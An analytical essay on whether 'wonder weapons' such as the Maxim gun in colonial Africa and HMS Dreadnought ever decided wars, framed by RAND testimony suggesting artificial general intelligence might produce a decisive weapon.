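# Wonder weapons in history, and whether artificial general intelligence would be different

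## What would it mean for a weapon to decide a war?

A wonder weapon is a new weapon that its owner expects to win a war or transform the balance of power by itself. The term translates the German *Wunderwaffe*, a label that Nazi Germany's propaganda ministry gave to various advanced weapons during the Second World War. As the war went worse for Germany from 1942 on, the regime promised its population such weapons more and more often. Most never got beyond a prototype, and most of those that reached the fighting came too late or in too small numbers to have much military effect. Germans still use the word, usually ironically, for something that will supposedly solve every problem at once.

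In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, used the phrase without irony in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) said that a "decisive wonder weapon" might suddenly emerge from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. His example was a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's defences that its owner could strike first and leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind.

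Mitre hedged this, and it was only one of five problems on his list. Under the next problem, he noted that, judging by the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. That is somewhat at odds with the idea of a sudden decisive weapon. But he took the idea seriously. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, he urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and the next day The Washington Times (2025) reported that RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for such weapons in cyberspace.

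A lot hangs on the word "decisive", which people use for achievements of very different sizes.

### Battle, campaign, war

A battle is a single engagement, and a campaign is a series of connected operations with one aim, such as taking a province or keeping a sea route open. A war ends when one side accepts the other's terms or can no longer fight. A weapon is decisive in the strict sense if it changes who wins the war. A weapon that only shortens a war by a year or saves a hundred thousand of your own soldiers has an enormous benefit, but it isn't decisive in this sense.

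Josef Joffe, a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, gives a recent example of the gap between levels. Israel's exploding pagers devastated the leadership of Hezbollah in Lebanon, but the Israeli army still had to fight its way forward afterwards, unit by unit and mile by mile. Joffe uses the standard of the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that the purpose of war was to make the opponent submit to one's will, and Hezbollah had not submitted.

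The natural test of whether a weapon decided a war is whether the winning side would have lost without it. In *Weapons for Strategic Effect* (2001), Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the American and British governments, complained that television history keeps confusing the weapons the winners fought with and the weapons that made them win. The Soviet T-34 tank and the American P-51 Mustang fighter look impressive on film, but the conditions that allowed them to do so well are harder to explain and make less engaging television.

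The test is also hard to run properly, because an army without the weapon would have put the steel and engineers into something else, and the generals would have fought differently. Gray gives the example of Allied tanks in 1944–45, which were inferior to German ones. The Allies could make up for this with aircraft, artillery, infantry, numbers, and attacks from the flank and rear. But he adds that if the German air force had not lost the air battle over Germany early in 1944, poor tank design might have been fatal to the Allied armies. A weapon's importance therefore depends on what other forces are in the fight, and anyone running the test has to specify what they are holding fixed.

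A weapon usually changes its owner's chance of winning a war rather than settling the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon raises that chance from 90% to 95%. The weapon is useful, but its owner would very probably have won without it. A weapon that raises the chance from 30% to 70% is decisive by any sensible definition. Historians can't estimate these numbers precisely, but asking for them requires anyone who calls a weapon decisive to describe how its owner would have lost without it.

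The test also works on losers, if you ask whether better use of the weapon would have saved them. Greenwood and Savage of the US Institute for Defense Analyses ask this about Germany's wonder weapons in *Technology and the Nature of War*. They think Germany would very likely still have lost to an alliance of most of the world's great industrial powers, though the last years of the war might have looked very different.

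Helicopters helped American forces win engagements in Vietnam but did not decide the war. They let General William Westmoreland, the American commander, put troops deep inside enemy-held jungle and mountains, and he probably could not have carried out his large "search and destroy" sweeps of 1966–67 without them. Their effect on the wider campaign is less clear. Some major operations drove North Vietnam's 9th Division, and later its 5th and 7th, out of the Iron Triangle, an area near Saigon, and seriously disrupted enemy command in the region. But the North Vietnamese withdrew into Cambodia, where American rules of engagement prevented a sustained pursuit, and the big battles of destruction that Westmoreland wanted were too rare to decide the campaign.

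The United States lost the war, so the helicopter did not decide it in America's favour, despite its success at lower levels. Greenwood and Savage blame flawed policy and strategy, above all the failure to stop troops entering the South through Laos and Cambodia. They think American technology could not win the war but did not cause the defeat either. Gray argues more harshly that incompetent strategy completely cancelled the potential of the new air-mobile units. Both accounts rely on the debatable assumption that the United States could have closed the border without unacceptable sacrifices. Even if that assumption is wrong, the helicopter still succeeded at lower levels without winning the war.

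### How an advantage goes away

Even a weapon that works can stop being an advantage. The most obvious reason is a countermeasure, meaning any device, tactic or organisation that reduces the weapon's effect. Countermeasures needn't be sophisticated. The withdrawal into Cambodia was one. In 1967 the United States began building the McNamara Line, a barrier of sensors, fences and obstacles across South Vietnam that was estimated to cost $3–5 billion. Greenwood and Savage recount that enemy countermeasures reduced the effectiveness of the completed parts. American forces have also used countermeasures successfully. Japanese military aviation had a clear technical lead over American in 1942, but in Gray's account American pilots more than made up for it by training in new dogfighting tactics.

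A rival can also imitate a capability by copying, stealing or buying it, or by inventing it independently. *War and Technology*, a 2007 essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, treats this as close to inevitable, arguing that any weapon used in war will sooner or later fall into the hands of the enemy, who will copy it. Joffe's example is the Maxim machine gun, which helped a British-led force win a very one-sided battle at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898. Automatic guns then spread around the world and killed soldiers on every side. Imitation is most dangerous when the rival is a peer, with comparable industry, science and armed forces. Gray thinks nobody should expect a lasting technological advantage over such a rival.

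Operational limits are the practical constraints on using a weapon: reliability, numbers, fuel, trained crews and repair. They can make a weapon fall short before the enemy does anything to counter it. Germany and the United States both began the Second World War with submarines whose torpedoes were highly unreliable. Gray points out that it is extraordinarily difficult to find a tactic that compensates for a torpedo that doesn't explode. British soldiers fighting the Zulus in the late 1870s had a similar problem with their new Martini-Henry rifles. As the rifle heated up, the metal cartridges expanded and the empty cases jammed, so soldiers had to fall back on their bayonets.

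Finally, the weapon may arrive too late or in too small numbers. Lead time is the interval between a working demonstration and use in numbers large enough to affect a campaign, and Germany's wartime programmes are the standard example of lead times that were too long. *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization for the US Army, found that the lag between a weapon's invention and its adoption alone was typically 15 to 20 years, more than twice as long as either world war.

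These problems make one another worse. A state can wait until it has built the weapon in large numbers, but that gives its rivals time to invent the same thing. Rushing a few into battle shows the enemy what to counter, and those few will probably still break down.

### Fuller and the sceptics

The boldest statement of the case for weapons comes from J.F.C. Fuller, a British general who planned tank tactics in the First World War. He claimed that the right weapons, if only someone can discover them, make up 99 per cent of victory. Surveying war from the classical world to 1945, Fuller (1998), in *Armament And History*, ranked armaments above skill, leadership, strategy and numbers as the cause of military success. (The date is that of a reissue; Fuller died in 1966.)

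Fuller's confidence is understandable. At Cambrai in 1917, his tank tactics helped the British infantry break 5 km into the German line, and church bells rang across Britain. But the Western Front Association's *General J.F.C. Fuller* also records that the tanks were slow, mechanically unreliable, and vulnerable to skilful artillery fire.

Taken literally, the 99 per cent figure can't be right or wrong, because weapons and skill multiply each other's effects. A superb rifle is nearly useless to a soldier who runs away, and courage is of little use without ammunition. Asking what share of the victory came from the weapons is therefore a bit like asking what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The charitable reading is that differences in weapons explain victory more often than differences in anything else do, which can be checked against cases.

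FPRI's essay argues that technological superiority alone "has seldom led to a decision", and that this is truer the longer a war lasts. Besides the argument from imitation, its reason is that many other things help settle a war. These include morale, cohesion and fighting power, which are all very hard to measure, and an enemy as intelligent and resourceful as you are. The essay allows one great exception, nuclear weapons, because no effective defence against them exists. Its evidence is the American record since 1945. In four major wars, generally with better technology than the enemy, the United States had drawn one (Korea), won one (the Gulf War of 1991), lost one (Vietnam), and looked likely in 2007 to lose the fourth, in Iraq. This record is weaker evidence about a war between peers, since the United States had limited stakes in these wars and could choose to withdraw.

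The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization reached a similar view from a much longer series of cases. Its researchers identified 18 major advances in the lethality of weapons, from the long Macedonian pike of the fourth century BC to the atomic bomb. They concluded that no weapon before the bomb had shifted the balance of power by its own lethality. New tactical systems had done so, often many years after the weapons in them first appeared. The nearest thing they found to an earlier exception was the German bomber. In the late 1930s, fear of it helped Hitler to consolidate his control of Central Europe, most clearly at Munich in 1938, even though the war later showed that bombing with ordinary explosives was less decisive than people had feared.

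The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) divides military theorists into "technocrats" and "humanists", who still disagree even about what caused the lopsided American-led victory over Iraq in 1991. The technocrats credit stealth aircraft, guided missiles and electronics, while the humanists attribute the scale of the victory mainly to better training, skill and dedication. The counterfactual test is hard to apply here, because the winning side had both advantages and no comparable force fought the same war with only one of them.

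The two sides disagree partly because they are comparing different armies. Even FPRI's essay says that the armies of 1918 would have easily beaten those of 1914, and the armies of 1945 those of 1939. Fuller seems right when one army is several years ahead, but peers rarely fall that far behind, so the sceptics seem right about armies of the same date. The case for AGI being different is that very rapid invention could open up such a gap between contemporaries.

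### Two biases in any list of cases

A list of famous weapons and their results makes new weapons look less decisive than they were, for a couple of reasons.

A technology that both sides adopt will look indecisive afterwards. By 1918 the German, British and French armies had all learned to combine artillery, infantry, aircraft and other arms in a way that none of them could have managed in 1914. Since they all had the skill and most of the equipment, neither explains much about who won. Yet an army that had skipped those four years of change would have faced destruction. The counterfactual test is about what would have happened if only one side had lacked the weapon. People who look back at a stalemate between two well-equipped armies tend to consider what would have happened if nobody had had it, which can have a completely different answer, and then conclude that the weapon hardly mattered.

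The other is that famous failures are much easier to find than little-known successes. Greenwood and Savage note that many of Germany's wonder weapons, including the Tiger and Panther tanks, the Me 262 jet fighter and the V-2 rocket, became household names among military history enthusiasts. They were dramatic, technically ahead of their time, and built by the side that lost, so they come to mind readily as examples. American weapons of the same period were less memorable because, according to FPRI, they stood out more for the scale, method and price of their production than for top performance.

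Researchers at the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization built an index of weapons' lethality by multiplying factors such as rate of fire, range, accuracy and reliability. To their surprise, the American 105 mm howitzer of the Second World War, an ordinary field gun, scored well above both smaller, faster-firing weapons and larger artillery pieces. They had not planned to study the howitzer, and had to add a case study to find out how the army had come to adopt it.

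## When did a gap in weapons decide wars?

Countries of similar strength rarely fall years behind one another in weapons, so the best place to look for a decisive gap is the colonial wars of the late nineteenth century, when European forces often fought people who relied on spears and old muskets. The Maxim gun became the symbol of the European victories. It contributed to them, but less than people usually assume.

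### The Maxim gun and the Ndebele

Hiram Maxim, an American-born inventor in London, demonstrated the first fully automatic machine gun in 1884. Earlier rapid-fire guns, such as the Gatling and the Gardner, fired only while someone turned a crank. The Maxim used the recoil from each shot, which pushed the barrel and the breech block behind it backwards together. After a short distance the block unlocked from the barrel and kept moving, pulling out the empty case and drawing a fresh cartridge from a belt. A spring then pushed the parts forward, loading the new cartridge. The gun kept firing as long as the gunner held down the trigger and the belt lasted. Water in a jacket around the barrel carried off the heat.

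In trials the Maxim gun fired 600 rounds a minute, about as many as 60 riflemen. This made it very attractive to a small expedition that expected a massed charge, since five Maxims added the firepower of 300 riflemen without the need to feed or pay them. The gun's main drawback was its complexity. Cross (2013), in *The Ordnance and Machine Guns of the British South Africa Company*, writes that the lock was virtually impossible to repair in the field, so each gun usually came with a spare lock.

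The Maxim gun's first big test came in October 1893, when the British South Africa Company, a chartered company run by the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, invaded the Ndebele kingdom in what is now western Zimbabwe. The main column had 672 white men, about 1,055 Shona auxiliaries, five Maxims, two hand-worked machine guns and three light artillery pieces. On 24 October it camped near the Shangani River in two linked defensive rings of wagons, and the Ndebele attacked before dawn. Zimbabwe Field Guide's *The Battle of Shangani (called Bonko by the amaNdebele)* reproduces accounts by Major Patrick Forbes, who commanded the column, and Sir John Willoughby, who was with it. Both men put the number of attackers at 5,000 or more, though a later reconstruction suggests that only about 3,800 fought.

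The Ndebele planned to creep up in the dark and rush in with stabbing spears. But some Shona on their way to fetch water ran into them and raised the alarm, and most of the attackers shot from the bush instead. Machine-gun fire drove them back, and a second attempt in daylight also failed. The column lost one white soldier and, by Willoughby's count, 23 Africans. Other participants put the African dead at 40 or more, some of whom the column's own Maxims had killed by mistake.

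Popular accounts give 1,500 Ndebele dead. Willoughby, who counted bodies afterwards, thought 500–600 killed and wounded was a fair estimate. The ammunition figures support him. Forbes reported 3,645 rounds from the rifles, Maxims and Nordenfelt gun, plus 400 from the Gardner. If he meant the whole column, 1,500 deaths would require roughly one death for every three bullets, and the defenders fired many of those in the dark at muzzle flashes. The Maxims can't have fired for long, because five of them alone could have used up all 3,645 rounds in under 75 seconds.

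The battle of Bembesi, a week later, is better evidence for the machine gun. Two royal regiments, about 1,400 young men, charged across some 400 yards of open ground at midday. They faced a Maxim, the Gardner, the Nordenfelt and 150 rifles, and more Maxims soon joined in. The regiments rallied at least three times and came within 110 yards. In Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Battle of Bembesi (called Egodade by the amaNdebele)*, Willoughby doubts that rifle fire alone would have stopped them, and reports that the Ndebele feared the Maxims more than the rifles. However, Cross says that the hand-cranked Gardner caused more casualties there than the Maxims. If so, rapid fire mattered more than Maxim's automatic mechanism, and armies could buy rapid-fire guns before he built his.

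The Company occupied the capital, Bulawayo, three days later, and the kingdom collapsed. Without machine guns, a column of 700 white soldiers and their allies might well have lost at Bembesi, deep in enemy territory, so the guns arguably decided the Company's war. It's less clear that they decided whether Britain would eventually conquer the kingdom, because the British government could have sent regular troops to avenge a defeat, as it had done elsewhere. On that view, the guns made conquest cheap enough for a private company to attempt.

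Maxim guns also had to be used carefully. When Forbes went north after the fleeing king, he wrongly believed most of the king's regiments had deserted. According to Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Forbes' retreat down the Shangani river in December 1893*, his column took only two Maxims and comparatively little ammunition. A patrol of 37 men went ahead without either gun, and the Ndebele surrounded them and killed 34.

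### Omdurman

The most famous of these victories came on 2 September 1898 in Sudan. General Herbert Kitchener led 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers against 35,000–50,000 men of the Mahdist State, an Islamic state that had driven Egypt out of Sudan in the 1880s. About 12,000 Mahdists and 48 of Kitchener's men died.

Joffe credits this to the Maxim, but Kitchener's army also had 80 artillery pieces, alongside 20 Maxims on land and 24 on gunboats. According to HistoryNet, the artillery opened fire at 3,000 yards, before the attackers had come within range of the Maxims. Churchill, who was there as a 23-year-old cavalry officer, writes in *The River War* that shrapnel burst along the Mahdist line while Kitchener's infantry fired until their rifles grew too hot to use and they had to borrow others from the reserve companies. Some Maxims ran out of cooling water and had to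 be refilled from soldiers' water bottles.

There is no reliable count of deaths by weapon, but Churchill reports that the attack stopped about 800 yards from the British division and came within 300 yards of the Sudanese battalions, who had only the older Martini-Henry rifle. This suggests that the better British rifles mattered a lot, though the Maxims beside the British brigades may explain part of the difference. Churchill also thought that a better-coordinated Mahdist attack would still have failed against "the power of the musketry", meaning rifle fire.

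Gunboats rescued Kitchener's Camel Corps, which thousands of Mahdists were about to cut off from the river. The first gunboat to arrive fired Maxims, quick-firing guns and rifles at short range. Later that day, a brigade under Hector MacDonald, supported by three artillery batteries and eight Maxims, repulsed an attack by the Mahdist ruler, the Khalifa (International Churchill Society, 2014).

Kitchener could bring all this to Omdurman because his engineers had laid a railway across some 230 miles of desert in 1897, bypassing a great bend of the Nile, and had then extended it south. It carried food, ammunition and gunboats in sections. Without it, he would have struggled to supply an army of this size so far from Egypt. He would very probably still have won without the Maxims, though he would have lost more men. The war continued after Omdurman until November 1899, when another Anglo-Egyptian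 force caught and killed the Khalifa.

### Headrick's package and Sharman's objection

The historian Daniel Headrick made the best-known case for looking at technologies together in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Steamboats and quinine came first in his account because an army had to survive the journey before it could fight. In 1841 a British expedition took steamers up the Niger and lost about a third of its Europeans, mostly to fever. In 1854 the crew of another steamer on the Niger took quinine regularly against malaria, and every European survived. Steamboats also let European forces attack far inland. During the First Opium War, British steamers helped carry the fighting up the Yangtze, threatening the Grand Canal and China's grain supply, and China came to terms in 1842.

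Firearms then made the fighting one-sided. Between the 1860s and the 1890s, European armies moved from muzzle-loaders to breech-loading rifles, which a soldier could reload while lying down, and then to magazine rifles, which held several rounds. Railways, steamship lines and telegraph cables helped governments hold and exploit what they had taken. Headrick thought that these tools made conquest cheap enough for existing motives to suffice, but he didn't claim that they created the desire for empire. His account also fits what happened to the Ndebele.

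*AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), cites Headrick to support the wider claim that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than specific weapons have. Quinine is a good example because it isn't a weapon.

The political scientist J.C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that superior arms do not explain European expansion, because between about 1500 and 1800 Europeans had no general military superiority over the powers of Asia and Africa. In his account, they relied on local allies, on the diseases they brought to the Americas, and on deference to rulers they could not beat. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of indigenous allies, after smallpox had ravaged the city. In Africa,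 disease worked against Europeans and for centuries helped confine most of them to the coast.

Most of this is compatible with Headrick, because Sharman's main evidence comes from before quinine, steamboats and breech-loaders. Sharman's argument is a strong objection to using Cortés to show that a few men with guns can conquer an empire, but a much weaker objection to a claim about 1898. Allies still mattered in the later wars. About two-thirds of Kitchener's army was Egyptian and Sudanese. At Shangani, Shona auxiliaries outnumbered the white soldiers, and the attack hit their camp first, which gave everyone else time to reach the guns.

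### When the better-armed side lost

Better weapons were not enough for the British to win at Isandlwana. On 22 January 1879, about 20,000 Zulus overran a camp there and killed more than 1,300 of its roughly 1,800 defenders. The defenders had breech-loading rifles and two field guns, while most of the Zulus had spears and some had old firearms. Some rifles jammed, but deployment was a bigger problem. The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had taken about half his force to look for the Zulu army and had not formed the wagons into a defensive laager. The remaining troops spread out in a thin line well in front of the camp, and the Zulus got around its ends.

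At least a thousand Zulus died winning the battle, and the Zulu army couldn't easily replace them. Britain was able to recover from its defeat by sending reinforcements. In July, Chelmsford advanced on the Zulu capital with about 5,000 men in a tight square and broke the Zulu army in under an hour, even though his Gatling guns jammed.

Two battles at El Teb in Sudan, fought in the same month, are a closer comparison. On 4 February 1884, about 1,000 Mahdists routed an Egyptian force of some 3,500 and killed or captured most of it. On 29 February, about 4,500 British and Indian troops with 22 artillery pieces and six machine guns beat a much larger Mahdist army there and lost 28 dead. The British force had more firepower than the Egyptian one, but the Egyptians also had far better weapons than the Mahdists. Discipline was probably the main difference, as the Egyptians panicked and the British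 held together.

Adwa was different because Ethiopia had largely closed the gap in weapons before the battle. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery, some from Italy. On 1 March 1896 he had around 100,000 men, most of them with firearms, against fewer than 18,000 Italian and Eritrean troops. The Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, sent his brigades through mountains at night. They lost touch with one another, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. About 6,000 of Baratieri's men died. Ethiopian losses were also in the thousands, but Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year. Ethiopia had countered Italy's weapons by buying similar ones, and it was politically united enough to bring them to one place.

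Buying weapons closed the gap only for a while. Ethiopia had little arms industry, so it couldn't keep up with the next generation of equipment. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas, and took Addis Ababa within eight months.

### The conditions for a decisive gap

A country without an arms industry depends on foreigners for rifles, spare parts and, above all, ammunition. For much of Africa, that supply also shrank when it was most needed. In the Brussels Act of 1890, a treaty aimed mainly at the slave trade, the colonial powers agreed to restrict imports of modern firearms and ammunition into a broad belt of the continent between 20° north and 22° south. Both Bulawayo and Omdurman lay inside this belt. Enforcement was patchy, and the Ethiopian purchases show that a determined state could still buy arms if it found a willing seller.

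Rifles alone didn't close the gap either. Lobengula, the Ndebele king, had Martini-Henrys that Rhodes had supplied in payment for a mining concession. Forbes claimed that the Ndebele thought raising the sights made a rifle shoot harder, so nearly all their shots went high (Zimbabwe Field Guide reproduces the remark). Forbes had fought against them and was explaining his own low losses, but other witnesses agreed that the Ndebele shot poorly. A year of practice would have helped them more than a few hundred extra rifles.

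The Ndebele had a week after their defeat at Shangani before they fought the column again. When one of the beaten regiments reported the defeat to the king, the two royal regiments laughed at it, according to wounded prisoners cited in Zimbabwe Field Guide. Lobengula had given sensible orders to attack the column at river crossings, where the wagons were strung out and the guns were hard to use, but his best troops disobeyed and charged a defended laager. By the rising of 1896 the Ndebele had adapted. They killed scattered settlers, then fought from the caves and boulders of the Matobo Hills, where machine guns had few good targets. Rhodes eventually negotiated peace with their leaders there. *Cecil Rhodes racial segregation in the Cape Colony and violence in Zimbabwe* records that the Company also seized or destroyed grain stores and crops in 1896–97.

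The most important condition may be that the weaker side massed in the open. An early machine gun was heavy and worked best from a prepared position, so it was mainly a defensive weapon. Invaders could conquer with it only because their enemies kept attacking them. Churchill reports that Kitchener's generals were happy to fight any number of Mahdists on the plain but wanted to occupy Omdurman before the enemy could get back among the houses. The Mahdists could have inflicted far more casualties by staying in the city, though that would not have cut Kitchener's railway.

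A gap in weapons can decide a war even when only some of these conditions hold. The Zulus adapted well enough to win at Isandlwana but still lost the war to Britain, a richer state that could invade again. Several of the conditions also held outside Africa, for Iraq's army in the open desert in 1991. But they rarely hold between peers, who make their own weapons and can usually survive long enough to adapt.

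### 1914

By 1914 every major European army had machine guns, many of them Maxims or close descendants. The British started the war with two per battalion and the Germans with six per three-battalion regiment, which is the same ratio. Each side could now shoot down an advancing enemy as Kitchener's army had shot down the Mahdists.

Commanders knew about machine guns, but many still thought that speed, artillery support and determination would carry an attack through. On 22 August 1914 about 27,000 French soldiers died, mostly in attacks and sudden encounters with German troops in Belgium and Lorraine. Artillery and rifles caused many of the deaths, as they had at Omdurman. By the end of the year the armies in the west had dug trenches from the North Sea to Switzerland, where soldiers on both sides sheltered from each other's machine guns.

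## Why did the dreadnought give Britain no lasting lead?

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so far ahead of earlier ones that people soon called later battleships dreadnoughts and older ones pre-dreadnoughts. Germany had a ship of the same kind in service less than three years later. Britain still had the larger fleet when war began in 1914, but that was because of its shipyards and tax revenue, and it would very probably have had the larger fleet without the new design.

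### What the ship combined

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four heavy guns and a larger number of medium ones. The medium guns could fire much faster, which made them useful at short range. But gunnery officers in Britain and the United States began to expect battles at 6,000 yards or more, partly because torpedoes made it dangerous to come closer. At that distance a heavy shell took about eight seconds to arrive, and gunners corrected their aim by watching where the splashes rose. Splashes from heavy and medium guns were hard to tell apart, so the corrections were unreliable on a ship with both.

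*Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side at once. Its only other guns were light ones for driving off torpedo boats. *Lord Nelson*, which Britain was building at the same time, had four 12-inch and ten 9.2-inch guns. Observers high on *Dreadnought*'s mast measured the range, and electrical instruments passed it to the turrets. The designers put the mast behind a funnel, so smoke often blocked the observers' view. Steam turbines, in which steam spins blades instead of pushing pistons, drove the ship at 21 knots. *Lord Nelson* could reach only 18, so a captain with turbines could choose the range at which to fight.

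The naval annual *Jane's Fighting Ships* rated the new ship as equal to two or three ordinary battleships. This was a problem for Britain, which owned more ordinary battleships than any other country. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, explained why to Parliament in March 1909 (Hansard, 1909). He compared a battleship to a factory machine whose output is fighting capacity. A better machine doesn't make the old ones useless, he said, but it means the owner should scrap them sooner. Britain had about fifty battleships fit for the line of battle, and McKenna said that "their life has been shortened".

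Sandhaus writes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the dreadnought eliminated Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opportunity. This slightly overstates the change, since McKenna expected many of the older ships to be useful for years. Britain had more old ships to lose, but *Dreadnought* also reduced the value of everything Germany had built since starting its naval expansion in 1898, according to an article in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War.

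### Other navies had the same idea

Other countries had the same idea. In a 1903 piece in *Jane's*, which any navy could read, the Italian naval architect Vittorio Cuniberti had proposed a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns. Japan and the United States were both working on such ships before Britain laid *Dreadnought*'s keel.

| Ship | Keel laid | In service | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Satsuma* (Japan) | May 1905 | 1910 | four 12-inch, twelve 10-inch |
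| *Dreadnought* (Britain) | October 1905 | December 1906 | ten 12-inch |
| *South Carolina* (United States) | December 1906 | 1910 | eight 12-inch |
| *Nassau* (Germany) | July 1907 | October 1909 | twelve 11-inch |

Japan had planned twelve 12-inch guns for *Satsuma* but could not get enough of them. The Americans began designing *South Carolina* in 1904 but were slow to build it. Its turrets were arranged so that it could fire as many heavy guns to one side as *Dreadnought* could, with two fewer aboard.

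Secrecy didn't help much. Portsmouth dockyard screened the ship from view and tried to pass it off as an ordinary battleship. But the German naval attaché had reported early in 1905 that a new type was coming, and by that autumn Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval programme, had decided to match it. Germany also did not need to copy every feature to compete. Its first dreadnought, *Nassau*, still used piston engines.

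Britain's real advantage was speed of construction. The dockyard got the first ship to sea in a year by stockpiling material and prefabricating parts months before the official start, then putting up to 3,000 men on a 69-hour week. However, the Admiralty, which ran the navy, had decided to order no more until it had tested that ship. Parliament then cut the 1906 programme from four large ships to three, and the 1908 programme contained only two. McKenna said that Britain had tried to slow the competition by example and had failed. His figures imply that in March 1909 Britain had only four of the new ships in commission, counting battlecruisers, which had a dreadnought's heavy guns but gave up armour for speed. Germany had none. If war had broken out then, Britain would have had the only dreadnoughts in the North Sea. But it also had far more of the older battleships, so its lead in dreadnoughts,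 even at its widest, probably would not have been what decided the war.

### Did Britain have to go first?

Defenders of the decision usually argue that another country was about to build such a ship, so Britain should build one first. Cuniberti's article, *Satsuma* and the American design show that Britain could not have prevented the new type by ignoring it, but not that it had to hurry. Japan was a British ally, and the American ships only entered service in 1910, so waiting might have preserved the value of Britain's older fleet for another year or two.

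On the other hand, the country with the fastest shipyards loses the most by letting others start first. Germany also had the expense of widening the Kiel Canal, which linked its Baltic and North Sea ports, because dreadnoughts were too big for it. Engineers finished the work only in the summer of 1914.

This debate assumes that Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became the navy's professional head in 1904 and pushed the design through, wanted a lead in battleships over Germany. Historians disagree about that, and Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert think he did not really want battleships. According to the summary of their case in Matthew Seligmann's *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, Fisher hoped to replace battleships with battlecruisers, which could protect trade on distant routes. Destroyers and submarines armed with torpedoes would guard the British Isles against invasion more cheaply than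 a battle fleet could. The surviving papers mostly describe a conventional policy, but Sumida and Lambert argue that many of them were written to win over traditionalists, and that officials later destroyed some of the revealing ones.

Seligmann's main objection is that the argument has no independent test for which documents are honest. It treats papers that fit the theory as real policy and the others as propaganda. He concedes that about 98 per cent of the Admiralty's registered files are lost, but the registers survive, so anyone who claims that a file once existed should be able to find its entry. He also cites the war plans of March 1909, which were typed and went only to a few commanders, so they would have made poor propaganda. Under the plans, destroyers would watch the German coast while the 22 best battleships waited in the north and the 25 next best in the south. Fisher had also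 built up a new Home Fleet around the newest battleships and based it facing the North Sea.

Christopher Bell disputes a related claim, that by July 1914 the navy was about to carry out a revolution based on Fisher's ideas. According to the International Churchill Society (2015) summary of his reply to Lambert, Bell accepts that important changes were under way but thinks the revisionists exaggerate Fisher's influence.

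Seligmann seems to have the stronger argument about war plans. But the plans are weaker evidence of what Fisher wanted in 1905, before he had a fleet of dreadnoughts to plan with, and the programme that included *Dreadnought* had three battlecruisers and no other battleship. It's also doubtful that Germany was the main target. Dirk Bönker writes in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) that other concerns, including possible wars with France and Russia, drove British naval policy until well after 1906. If so, it is a little unfair to judge the ship as a failed attempt to shut Germany out of the naval race.

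### The scare of 1909

By 1909 Germany was certainly the main concern. A German law of 1908 had raised the building rate to four large ships a year, and McKenna told Parliament that Germany might be going faster still. Two years earlier Germany had hardly any slips (the sloping berths where yards build hulls) that could take a dreadnought. Now it had 14, with three more under construction. Krupp and other firms could make the guns, armour and mountings for eight battleships a year, a rate McKenna said would have seemed ridiculous two years before. He thought Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912, and he wanted Britain to be able to have 20.

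Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, was gloomier. The Spectator (1909) reported his calculation that Germany might have 13 ships to Britain's 10 as early as December 1910. According to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, Tirpitz replied that Germany would have only 13 in the autumn of 1912, and that he did not know where McKenna had got his larger figure.

Tirpitz was right. Germany had five such ships at the end of 1910 and 13 in late 1912. Seligmann (2010) found that the Admiralty did have intelligence behind its warnings, that much of it was accurate, and that the Admiralty's leaders were not being disingenuous, although these numbers make the scare look like a trick to get money for ships. Germany had developed the capacity to build faster, and at least one yard had got an early contract, apparently to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. The British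 were wrong to assume that Germany would use all its capacity.

The public demanded eight new ships, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and got them. The navy's budget rose from £35.1 million in 1909 to £40.6 million in 1910 (Hansard, 1910). The government's "People's Budget" included higher taxes on the wealthy to help pay for warships and old-age pensions. The House of Lords rejected it, which led to an election and a constitutional crisis, but the budget passed in April 1910.

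Germany found it harder to raise money. Its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, its parliament resisted new taxes, and it had to pay for the largest army in Europe west of Russia. Bönker thinks Britain's response decided the race almost as soon as it had begun, although German naval leaders were slow to admit it. In 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, against Germany's 26. Britain had finished 29 of its ships and Germany between 17 and 22, depending on whether one counts those just being completed.

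Building dreadnoughts took industrial capacity as well as money. McKenna explained that guns, mountings and armour were the bottleneck, because the firms that made them had no peacetime customers to keep extra capacity busy. The government therefore had to order these parts well before a yard laid the keel. Britain could do this for eight ships at once because it already had a very large armaments industry.

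The design kept spreading. Brazil had ordered three dreadnoughts, and by August 1909 a speaker in Parliament was worrying about four that Italy and Austria-Hungary were laying down (Hansard, 1909). Within five years of its launch, *Dreadnought* was inferior to newer battleships, many of them British. When a rival has the industry to copy a weapon, the inventor has to keep paying for better versions to hold the same position.

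### Jutland

The two main fleets fought only one major battle, off the coast of Denmark on 31 May and 1 June 1916. *Dreadnought* missed the battle because it was being refitted.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleships present | 28 | 16 |
| Battlecruisers present | 9 | 5 |
| Pre-dreadnoughts present | 0 | 6 |
| All warships present | 151 | 99 |
| Ships lost | 14 | 11 |
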